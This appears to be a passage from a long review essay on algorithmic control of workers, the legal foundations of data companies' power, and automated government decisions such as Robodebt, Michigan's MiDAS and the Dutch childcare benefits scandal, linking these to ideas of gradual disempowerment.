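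For her book *Data Driven* (2022), the sociologist Karen Levy studied American long-haul truckers through interviews and fieldwork with drivers, trucking firms and regulators. The law limits how long truckers may drive, and since December 2017 most have had to record their hours with a device connected to the engine instead of in a paper log, which was easy to falsify. Regulators wanted fewer exhausted drivers on the road. Levy found that employers built on the same technology to track a truck's location, speed and fuel use, which let remote dispatchers dispute a driver's judgement about whether he could keep driving. She argues that the device does not address the cause of the exhaustion, because firms generally pay by the mile and drivers earn little or nothing for hours spent waiting at loading docks. Scott, Balthrop and Miller found in 2021 that drivers obeyed the limits better under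 the new rule but that accidents did not fall.

Home care is a similar case. A 2016 federal law required aides paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. The law's supporters wanted to prevent fraud and wasted time. Alexandra Mateescu of Data & Society found that aides felt burdened and watched, and in some cases treated as criminals. Chen and Metcalf use her study to argue that officials misunderstood the work, much of which doesn't divide into separate tasks that an app can count.

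Software can also use such records to score workers and assign tasks. Alex Rosenblat, then at Data & Society, and Luke Stark described this at Uber in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). They spent nine months reading drivers' online forums and interviewed a small number of drivers. Uber called its drivers independent entrepreneurs, but they had only seconds to accept a trip, without seeing its destination or fare, and refusing too many trips put their accounts at risk. Passengers' star ratings took the place of a supervisor's evaluations, and a driver with a low average could lose access to the app. Rosenblat and Stark concluded that Uber controlled drivers largely by knowing things the drivers did not. Uber has since begun showing many drivers the destination and fare in advance, though drivers can't see how it calculates the fare.

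### A different wage for each worker

The legal scholar Veena Dubal examined ride-hail fares in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), after several years of fieldwork among drivers in California. Algorithmic wage discrimination is her term for using workers' personal data to set pay that constantly changes and differs between people doing the same work. Drivers told her it felt like gambling. She proposed banning the practice outright, because drivers who can't predict or compare their wages can hardly bargain over them.

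Her fieldwork is good evidence that drivers found their pay unpredictable, but much weaker evidence about why two drivers' pay differed. Uber could have inferred that one of them would accept less, or the two could have worked in different places at different times, and only the company's data could show which happened.

The second part of AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (April 2026) describes the same methods in hospitals and nursing homes. Apps such as ShiftKey and Clipboard Health let nurses and nursing assistants pick up single shifts. On many of them, software sets the pay, chooses the worker, records the hours and produces performance scores that affect which shifts and rates the worker sees next. Two workers in the same city with the same stated preferences may see different shifts at different rates. Some workers take distant or badly paid shifts to improve their standing. Declining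 or cancelling shifts can lower that standing or lead to deactivation, the equivalent of dismissal for workers the app does not formally employ.

Aisha, a nursing assistant in Georgia, competes for shifts on the ShiftKey app by offering to work for less than her peers. The app might recommend a bid of $23.25 an hour, or $186 for an eight-hour shift. ShiftKey deducts $7.97 for insurance and a "safety fee", and another $3.72 if she wants the money on a debit card. After both deductions she would keep $174.31, or $21.79 an hour before tax. She doesn't know what data the app holds on her or why some colleagues earn more for the same shift. Katie Wells (2026), who co-wrote the report, testified in June that ShiftKey and its competitors provide no paid sick leave or unemployment insurance.

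One customer, a hospital administrator, explained that without such a tool "we would probably blanket a pay increase for whoever picked up a shift". Suppose a hospital has ten shifts to fill, and nine nurses will work for $30 an hour but the tenth wants $40. If the hospital must pay everyone the same, it spends $400 an hour. If it can set each wage separately, it spends $310, and the nine nurses together earn $90 an hour less. The tenth nurse still earns $40, which helps explain why the apps can offer some attractive rates.

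### What interviews can and cannot show

The account of nurses' experiences is based on interviews conducted between November 2023 and September 2024 with 29 American workers on four platforms. Thirteen reported taking excessive risks with their own health and safety, and 14 said they could not make a living from the apps alone.

Interviews like these are a good way to find out how a system works in practice. Aisha has arrived at night to find a nursing home locked and nobody answering, which a company brochure would not mention. Fieldwork also shows how workers adapt, for example by accepting bad shifts to protect a score. These adaptations matter even when workers are wrong about the algorithm, because they act on what they believe.

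But interviews with 29 people can't show how common any of this is among gig nurses, and driver forums may overrepresent drivers with complaints. Without a comparison group, the interviews also can't show whether the nurses would do better at a staffing agency or on a hospital's payroll. Many of the nurses wanted more flexibility than ordinary jobs had given them.

It is also hard to separate the effects of the software from those of the contract. Aisha has no sick pay because ShiftKey treats her as an independent contractor, and she would still have none if a person handed out the shifts by telephone. Some nursing platforms employ their workers. Comparing pay, injuries and dismissals on the two kinds of platform would reveal more about the software's effects than more interviews would, but the companies do not share the records needed to do it.

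### Data & Society on AI policy and safety

Data & Society's researchers conclude from such studies that testing a model is not enough to show what it will do in use. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue that technical assessments alone are insufficient and that governments need people trained in the humanities and social sciences.

Their colleagues' best example is SepsisWatch, a successful program that Duke University Hospital introduced to help staff catch sepsis, a deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had thought mainly about doctors. Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins found that nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with the program and interpreting its output, and had to repair the routines it disrupted. An evaluation of the model's accuracy alone would have missed the labour that made it useful, and a hospital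 that bought the program and then cut nursing staff might not have got the same results.

Chen and Metcalf extend this to AI safety. They support technical fixes but object when these shift a harm somewhere less visible, as when OpenAI's efforts to filter abusive text relied on poorly paid workers in Kenya who had to read it. They want worker organising and labour law enforcement alongside technical rules. Their argument is persuasive for products already in use, but less helpful for a model that might behave dangerously during testing, before there is any workplace to study.

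More recently, the institute has studied why governments so rarely act on this kind of research. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) use two case studies to argue that researchers need lasting relationships with policymakers, and that putting findings into plainer language for them isn't enough.

### Needed, but with little bargaining power

Wells told Proof News that the threat at present is "less in terms of displacement of jobs and more in terms of degradation" (*Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*). Gradual disempowerment is mostly about displacement, where people lose influence as AI takes over their work.

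Workers can lose much of their influence even while employers need them as much as ever. American hospitals need nurses badly, yet Aisha has almost no say over her pay or conditions, because the hospital needs somebody to fill the shift, not her in particular. Employers' dependence on workers gives them influence only if they can withhold their labour together or leave for something better. The Tavistock miners worked side by side and could slow down as a group. Aisha says she often feels "on an island by myself", and the arbitration clauses in platform contracts keep most workers like her out of class-action lawsuits.

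This complicates the idea of implicit alignment but doesn't refute it. A hospital still has to raise its offer when nobody takes a shift, and that pressure would disappear if a machine could do the work. Gig nurses have kept this leverage but lost much of the rest. The workplace studies suggest that implicit alignment always depended partly on unions, employment law and workers who knew one another.

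The platforms also seem to consider the law important. Since 2022, legislators in at least 17 states have introduced bills to treat nursing apps as a new kind of business, separate from staffing agencies, and five of the companies have lobbied for such bills. A Wisconsin senator defended one bill, which failed, by comparing the apps to an online bulletin board, but the apps also set wages and score workers. Utah passed a law describing the workers as independent contractors, while New York placed the apps under its rules for staffing agencies.

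## How law builds the power of data companies

Utah and New York responded to the same nursing apps with different laws, so the same app is now a different kind of business in each state. Scholars of law and political economy think law made technology companies powerful in the first place, by determining what they could take, what they could keep secret and which harms they had to pay for. They disagree with the usual view that technology changes the world and law catches up years later.

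*Between Truth and Power* (Cohen, 2019) gives the most complete version of this argument. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, calls law "one of the moving parts". Companies find new uses for old rights and immunities, and courts and regulators change as they deal with the results. For example, regulators have moved towards informal standards worked out among technical experts, which gives companies more places to apply pressure. Cohen rejects both the story in which law should get out of technology's way and the one in which "fundamentally nonhuman" AI ends more humane traditions of governance, because both treat law as fixed.

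Cohen calls the present economy informational capitalism, a term she takes from the sociologist Manuel Castells. Profit in this economy depends chiefly on controlling data, software and networks, and legal rules make that control possible. It includes businesses other than internet companies, such as a nursing home that fills its shifts through ShiftKey.

### What the law does for Google

Google is a good test of the argument because it depends heavily on things nobody formally owns. American copyright does not cover facts, and no statute makes a record of someone's searches the property of the searcher or of Google. *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, Kapczynski's 2020 review of Cohen's book, explains how companies control such things anyway.

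Patents are the most familiar instrument. Google's founders patented their method of ranking web pages, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, received 2,698 American patents in 2024, according to *The Platform-Property Paradox* (Guggenberger 2026). But a patent lasts only twenty years from filing, so the first ranking patent, filed in January 1998, has expired, and Google still dominates search. Kapczynski thinks trade secrecy and contract matter more than patents.

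Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection has no time limit. In 1939, the standard summary of American law confined it to things like formulas and customer lists in continuous business use. A model law of 1979 dropped that condition, so even the results of failed research could qualify. Congress added a federal right in 2016. Google can therefore keep its ranking methods secret indefinitely, and an employee who reveals them may be committing a crime. In a later history, Kapczynski traces how the justification for trade secrecy moved from fair dealing between businesses to economic efficiency.

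Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) shows how legal secrecy combines with other kinds. A company can lock information away, bind people by law to keep quiet about it, or bury it in documents too long and complicated to follow. Pasquale objects that companies learn more and more about individuals, while individuals learn less and less about the companies. He would let qualified outsiders inspect Google's formula for ranking pages, but he doesn't want Google to make all of it public, since spammers would use it to push their pages up the rankings.

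A contract normally binds only the people who agree to it, but if everyone who might want a company's data has signed, the contract works much like ownership of that data. Google's users, advertisers and app developers all have to accept its terms and can't negotiate them. American courts generally enforce such terms once a person has clicked "I agree", and sometimes when the person has merely kept using the service. Privacy law can strengthen the company's position, because a user's consent gives Google access to the data without giving it to rivals.

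Anti-hacking law backs up the contracts, although courts have narrowed it. LinkedIn tried to use it to stop a small company, hiQ, from copying LinkedIn members' public profiles. A federal appeals court sided with hiQ in 2019, and the Supreme Court later told that court to reconsider. The companies settled in 2022, and the settlement barred hiQ from copying profiles in breach of LinkedIn's terms of service, which gave LinkedIn through contract much of what it had wanted from anti-hacking law.

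Google also needs protection from lawsuits by people its services hurt. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally prevents someone defamed in a YouTube video from suing YouTube as the publisher if somebody else uploaded it. Guggenberger compares this to a right to pollute. In 1610, English courts were telling landowners not to use their property in ways that injured others, whereas a platform covered by Section 230 generally doesn't have to compensate people injured by what its users post.

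Finally, Google has used free-speech law against people who object to its rankings. A website called Search King sued in the early 2000s, alleging that Google had maliciously demoted it. The court held that the rankings were Google's opinions and that the First Amendment protected them. Google later commissioned a paper by legal scholars making the same argument. Kapczynski replies that if all software counted as speech, Volkswagen could object on constitutional grounds to an order to fix the code in its polluting diesel cars. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court strengthened the platforms' position by treating a platform's selection of posts as expression, but it left open the case of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour.

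### Protection from voters

Kapczynski adds that some of these rules make it hard for a later legislature to change the law, a point Cohen's book treats only briefly. She calls this "encasement", a word she takes from the historian Quinn Slobodian.

Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to tell the state what was in their cigarettes and allowing officials to publish the ingredients if that could benefit public health. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck it down because publication would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. If a state ordered Google to publish its ranking formula, Google would probably object on the same grounds and on free-speech grounds. Trade agreements also limit regulation. The 2019 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids each government from requiring companies to keep data on local servers as a condition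 of doing business.

The protection has gaps, however. Judge Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share part of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. Google has appealed.

Guggenberger goes furthest in attributing the power of companies like Google to law, arguing that concentration in digital markets results primarily from how law designs property. Email supports this argument. Like a social network, it becomes more useful as more people join, but anyone can set up a server and write to anyone else, so no single company captures that value. Facebook, by contrast, made outside developers agree not to compete with its core services, which the law allowed.

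Google handled about 92% of the world's searches in 2019, including in many countries that have nothing like Section 230 or the First Amendment. Those two laws can't be necessary for its dominance, although contract and trade secrecy law, which exist almost everywhere, might be. Google's search engine was also better than its rivals' when people first switched to it, so it is safer to conclude that law allowed a good product to become a durable monopoly.

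### Surveillance capitalism and its critics

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is much better known than Cohen's book. Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that Google at first used records of people's searches to improve its search engine. In 2002 it found that the records could also predict which advertisements a person would click on, and began to auction those predictions to advertisers. Better predictions required more data, so companies put sensors in phones, televisions and thermometers. Zuboff fears that they will move from predicting behaviour to controlling it.

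Kapczynski admires the description but doubts the theory. In one study of ads matched to people's personalities, companies gained about one extra purchase for every 7,700 people targeted. This result is a good reason to distrust executives who boast that their ads control minds, but it shows little about how persuasive a chatbot could be when it can argue with one person for an hour.

Her larger objection is that Zuboff focuses so much on individual autonomy that she says little about monopoly, workers or inequality. Zuboff's preferred model is Apple, which sells devices and collects less data, and she mentions its low-tax arrangements and treatment of factory workers only in passing. The critic Evgeny Morozov made a related complaint in 2019, that Zuboff objects to surveillance but not to capitalism.

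Zuboff and Kapczynski also disagree about a debt collector. Zuboff describes a man who came to repossess an elderly couple's car, learned that they were choosing between medicine and car payments, and paid the debt himself. Today a lender can disable the car remotely. Kapczynski objects that nobody should have to rely on a collector's kindness, and she is right about the couple. But Kulveit and colleagues would point out that a person ordered to repossess a car can refuse, and that software that disables cars removes that possibility for every debtor at once.

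Kapczynski also rejects Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalism grew in a space without law, because a rule that lets the first comer take something is still a rule. In 1990, for instance, the California Supreme Court ruled against John Moore, a leukaemia patient who claimed ownership of cells that his doctors had used, without telling him, to create a patented cell line. The court rejected his claim partly because such claims might discourage medical research, and the patent holders kept the profits. *The Biopolitical Public Domain* (Cohen, 2018) describes a similar arrangement for personal information, which the law presents as raw material that companies may freely take.

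### One person's data describes other people

Salomé Viljoen explained in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) why letting each person refuse or demand payment doesn't solve the problem of companies taking data. Companies value data mostly because it reveals how groups of people behave, so one person's data also provides information about similar people.

Suppose a life insurer persuades 10,000 customers to share their medical and shopping records. It discovers that people of a certain age who work nights and live in certain districts are four times as likely as other customers to die during a ten-year policy, 8% against 2%. One customer in ten fits this description, including Maria, who has never shared a medical record. Without the data, the insurer would have assumed that every customer had the average risk of 2.6%, for an expected payout of $2,600 on a $100,000 policy. It now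 expects to pay $8,000 on Maria's policy and charges her accordingly. Her refusal to share her records did not protect her, and no one customer among the 10,000 could have protected her by refusing, because the pattern would still have shown up in the records of the other 9,999. Paying people for their data would not help Maria either, because the insurer would pay the 10,000 who shared it.

Viljoen concludes that people need to decide through democratic institutions which uses of data to allow. She does not oppose data collection itself, since the same records might help a city find out why its night workers are dying. Her theory convincingly explains why individual consent fails, but it can't settle whose interests should prevail when they conflict. For example, the insurer's discovery also lets it charge day workers less.

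The same logic applies to automation. A translator who keeps her work out of an AI company's training data still has to compete with a model trained on other translators' work, so refusing gives her no bargaining power unless many translators refuse together.

### Is this still capitalism?

In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis argues that capitalism has already given way to something worse, in which platforms have replaced markets and rent has replaced profit as the driving force. Amazon decides which goods each customer sees and charges sellers for access, though it looks like a market. Varoufakis compares those sellers to vassals, and ordinary users to serfs who add to the platform's value without pay. He also blames central banks, whose cheap money after the 2008 financial crisis paid for much of the building of these platforms.

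Morozov's *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) had answered earlier versions of this thesis, including essays by Varoufakis. He argues that capitalists have always used state favours and outright seizure alongside wage labour, so finding these in Silicon Valley does not show that a new system has begun. He also sees Google as an ordinary capitalist firm that invests heavily to produce something and sell it. The big technology companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, which supports his view, because a lord with captive serfs would have much less reason to invest so heavily.

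Sellers on Amazon have little choice, as Varoufakis says, but a monopoly is enough to explain that, and capitalism has often produced monopolies. The label "feudalism" still matters because people draw remedies from it. Slobodian (2019) made this point about Zuboff and others, warning that metaphors "inadvertently imply solutions". If the problem is feudalism, restoring competitive markets seems liberating, but Morozov would expect those markets to reproduce many of the same problems.

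In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Cohen turns from companies to the people who control them. She argues that theories of digital power have neglected oligarchy, the use of extreme personal wealth to secure lasting personal advantage. The concept fits Google fairly well, since its two founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet through a special class of shares.

### *How AI Destroys Institutions*

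Two other law professors reach a conclusion much closer to those found in AI safety research. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that current AI systems are likely to destroy the rule of law, universities and the free press. These institutions last because people inside them can question decisions, learn from mistakes and change the rules while the public still sees the results as legitimate. AI weakens expertise when people hand over the work that would have taught them. It also cuts short the debate that is supposed to precede decisions and isolates people who used to depend on one another.

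For example, a junior lawyer who drafts a brief learns the law and may discover that her firm's argument is bad. If one model writes the brief and another summarises it for the judge, the case may have the same outcome, but fewer people will understand why or be able to object. According to Hendrix's (2026) summary of their view in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, this mostly happens when AI works exactly as intended.

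That is close to gradual disempowerment, since nobody seizes power and each use of AI may look reasonable. But Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to stop serving people once those institutions no longer need them, whereas Hartzog and Silbey expect the institutions to fall apart. A court that ran smoothly on AI while ignoring the public would fit the first prediction much better than the second.

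The paper is too certain, because it argues mainly from how AI systems are designed. Even if a design makes harm easy, we can't infer from it how often harm occurs or whether courts and universities will adapt. Cohen's history gives some reason to expect that they will, since legal institutions changed profoundly when industrialisation disrupted them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper but notes that its criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible AI system.

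### If AI systems ran the company

Which of its legal advantages would a company like Google keep if AI systems made most of its decisions, setting prices, writing code and answering complaints, while a few people held the shares?

Trade secrecy would survive, because the law protects information that is valuable and well hidden, whether or not a person thought of it. It would probably also grow stronger, because human employees are the main way that secrets get out. They change jobs and take what they know with them, and a few become whistleblowers. A company with hardly any employees would have fewer such leaks, unless its AI systems were insecure. Contract would survive too, since standard terms already take effect without anyone reading them.

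Patents and copyright would weaken more. American appeals courts have held that a patent needs a human inventor (2022) and that a copyright needs a human author (2025). A company could keep a few people who contribute enough to count as inventors or authors, or it could rely on secrecy, which would leave the public knowing even less. Section 230 might also cover less of the business. It protects a company from liability for what other people post, and courts have not settled whether it extends to text generated by the company's own model.

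Free speech is the hardest case. Justice Barrett asked in *Moody* whether the First Amendment would protect a platform whose owners had left decisions about hateful posts to an AI system. Perhaps no person would then have expressed anything. Google could answer that choosing the system was itself expressive. Kapczynski holds that the First Amendment exists so that people can take part in governing themselves, which would weaken Google's claim further.

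Secrecy and contract, the instruments most likely to survive, are also the ones Kapczynski considers most important to platforms today. They depend on courts to enforce them, but they work whether or not the company needs workers. AI systems running a corporation would not need legal personhood of their own to benefit from them, because the corporation would already have it.

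## When government decisions are automated

Someone who dislikes Google can use another search engine, but a disabled person who relies on state-funded care has nowhere else to apply. Partly for this reason, courts and legislatures have long required officials to explain their decisions. Due process is the right to notice, reasons, a hearing and correction when an authority decides against a person. Well before the current generation of AI, lawyers began to worry about how software affects this right. Most of the systems they studied were simple, including two of the most harmful, which did little more than divide one number by another.

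### Programmers who make rules by accident

Under American law, an agency that wants to make a general rule usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments, while an agency that cuts off one person's benefits has to notify that person and hear their side. Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software combines rulemaking with individual decisions and escapes the safeguards of both. Programmers often change a policy unintentionally when they translate it into code, and the altered rule then governs every case.

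One of her examples is a federal rule that limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The rule had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. People covered by an exception would then lose their food stamps under a rule that no legislator had approved.

Colorado made mistakes of this kind after it launched a new benefits system in September 2004. The system issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. It ended some breast cancer patients' health coverage because of income limits that were not in the law, and it made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars. The share of the state's food stamp decisions that were wrong rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, compared with 5.5% nationally.

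A hearing might not have helped. The system kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so claimants couldn't tell whether a caseworker had typed in the wrong income or a programmer had written the wrong rule. Hearing officers also tend to assume that computers are right, which psychologists call automation bias. An expert could examine the code, but American courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its likely benefit. Suppose the expert charges $50,000 and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. The expense looks absurd for one person, but if the same faulty code has cut off 5,000 people, their combined loss is $15 million. Citron wants courts to weigh the expense against the losses of everyone affected.

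She also wants agencies to keep audit trails, publish their source code, and test each system on difficult hypothetical cases written by independent experts. Hearing officers would have to explain any reliance on a computer's decision. Agencies would not automate rules that call for judgement, such as those that let people plead extenuating circumstances. This is good advice for software made of written rules, but it works less well for machine learning, where publishing the code reveals little because the "rule" is a large set of numbers that nobody wrote.

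### Why agencies have power at all

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, ask whether agencies that automate still deserve their authority. The American constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, yet agencies make rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them. The usual justification is that modern life is too complicated for legislators, whereas agencies have expertise and can use discretion when circumstances change. Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up both when it hands decisions to software it does not understand. They ask why Congress would not then hire the software company directly.

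Their main example comes from Arkansas, where nurses used to visit disabled people at home to assess how much care they needed. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm, which reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a way to reach the toilet. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and that they had missed errors that the residents' lawyers found. The court ordered the state to stop using the algorithm.

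In Houston, a school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test scores, and teachers with poor ratings could lose their jobs. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that this violated due process because the teachers had no way to check their scores. He added that the company could keep the formula secret, but the district could not then base dismissals on it.

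Calo and Citron admit that the cases that reach court may be unusually bad, though those cases may also be a small part of a larger problem. They do not want to ban the technology, and they think agencies could use it to model the effects of a policy before adopting it. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. He thinks algorithms might carry out the wishes of democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do, and worries mainly that an automated state would lack empathy.

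In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt make a different objection, that writers on this subject confuse legitimacy with good qualities such as accuracy and expertise. They would base legitimacy on consent, public reasons and democratic authorisation instead. Calo and Citron can answer that American courts do justify agencies' power by pointing to expertise. But if their case rests on expertise, it weakens as software improves. An algorithm that assessed care needs better than any nurse would pass their test, even if the people it assessed had no say in its use.

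### Buying software, buying policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, attribute officials' use of systems they couldn't explain to the way governments buy software. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Wisconsin forbids judges to use gender as a factor in sentencing. The case went to the state's highest court, but no court established how COMPAS used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that state officials had ever discussed the question, and they conclude that the vendor decided it.

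Other choices are harder to notice. Suppose a program screens 1,000 benefit claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. At one setting, it catches 45 of the fraudulent claims but also flags 200 honest claimants. At another, it catches 25 and flags only 20 honest claimants. Choosing between these settings means deciding how many honest people the state may wrongly flag to catch one fraudulent claim. The public could comment on that choice if an agency proposed it as a regulation, but if the vendor makes it, people outside the company may never learn that there was a choice.

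Procurement law does little to expose such decisions, because it exists mainly to secure fair bidding and good prices, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. The legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied the algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most of the agencies did not have this information. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat the design of such systems as policymaking, with expert advice and public participation. They also favour "contestable design", in which software shows its built-in value judgements so that staff can question them.

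It is not clear how much government AI comes from vendors. A 2020 study cited by Calo and Citron found that federal agencies had built 53% of their applications themselves. Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that vendors had supplied over half of federal AI tools, according to *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), and experts expect the share to be higher in state and local government. Building software in-house does not guarantee its quality, however. A contractor built the engine of Colorado's benefits system, but the state's own programmers encoded the policy.

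### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment benefit report their income every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government checked these reports against annual figures from the tax office. It averaged each person's annual income across the year, as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

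For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lose her job and earn nothing in the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. In a slightly simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She reports her income honestly and correctly receives A$550 a fortnight while out of work, or A$7,150 in total. On the averaged figures, she should have received only A$100 a fortnight. The government would therefore demand A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850 that she did not owe.

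Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but they usually investigated a mismatch before claiming money. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the averaged figure themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. If they did not respond, the government used that figure. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from more than 430,000 people.

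A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention this. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denied. She also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

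People could challenge their debts at hearings throughout the scheme. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding public judgment, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. Hearings could cancel one person's debt but left the rule in place, which is close to the problem Citron had described nine years earlier.

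### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan made almost the same mistake, using quarterly instead of annual earnings. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which cost about $45 million and which the agency expected to eliminate 400 jobs, a third of its staff. MiDAS spread a claimant's earnings evenly across the weeks of a quarter. If the claimant had reported no income for one of those weeks, the software treated the discrepancy as fraud.

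The penalty was four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds without a court order. Many people never saw the accusation because it was sent to online accounts they no longer checked. Calo and Citron report that fines rose from $3 million to $69 million in the first year.

Grant Bauserman did see his notice. He had collected benefits until March 2014, and in December the agency told him he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it conceded that he had been entitled to all the benefits and had concealed nothing.

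The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final review, which gives a better picture, covered 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed, according to the agency's announcement, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency originally decided | Cases | Findings reversed |
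|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 reversals, or 70%. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, as Michigan Public (2017) reported.

The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received too much money, but without intending fraud. The 70% is therefore the share of fraud findings that were reversed, not the share of people who owed nothing. But the agency's claim about overpayments is hard to check. In its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases that staff had handled, averaging accounted for 72% of reversals. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. In many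 of these cases, nobody seems to have established what the claimant earned in a given week.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violations of due process. It did not decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

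The Dutch system did use machine learning. Working parents in the Netherlands can claim back much of the cost of childcare, and from 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who examined high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

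The model mattered less than the repayment rule the tax authority then applied. If a parent received €10,000 for childcare but could not prove that she had paid her own €500 share, the authority demanded the whole €10,000. Tens of thousands of families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax authority.

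An error rate like Michigan's would mean little here. Many of the parents had made a small mistake on a form, so selecting them counted as correct. A more accurate model would have selected more parents like them, and more people would have been ruined.

### Does it help to keep a person in charge?

Governments usually respond to such scandals by promising that a person will make the final decision. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned decisions made entirely by software, while others told officials to use their discretion or required their involvement to be "meaningful".

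Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. People defer to bad advice and override good advice. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions about defendants than the score alone did, and the score influenced them in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants. Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable and let officials and vendors blame whoever approved the result. He proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit the plan to democratic review.

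Michigan's figures broadly support him. The agency still reversed 44% of the fraud findings in cases an investigator had handled. That is well below 85%, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. Appeals are more encouraging. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them. The judges often had facts from claimants that the agency had never seen. A person who hears new evidence and has the authority to act on it is a much better safeguard than one who only approves a computer's conclusion.

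### Amsterdam and Washington since 2025

Amsterdam tried to build a model, called Smart Check, that would select welfare benefit applications for investigation and satisfy the critics. According to a June 2025 account by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city chose a model whose reasoning staff could inspect, hired outside experts and tested for bias. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients, who opposed the idea.

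The first version of the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers corrected this, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model was biased against women and Dutch citizens instead, and it worked no better than caseworkers. The city abandoned it. Testing kept the harm small, but it also showed that careful design had not produced a system worth using.

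The US federal government has moved faster. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that a programmer from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, had used an AI model to choose which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. The model read only the first few pages of each contract and valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Staff were supposed to check the list before cancelling anything.

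In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Only a licensed clinician can refuse approval, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save. The contract itself therefore sets a policy on how cautious to be, much as Mulligan and Bamberger warned.

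### Would a state that needed people less treat them worse?

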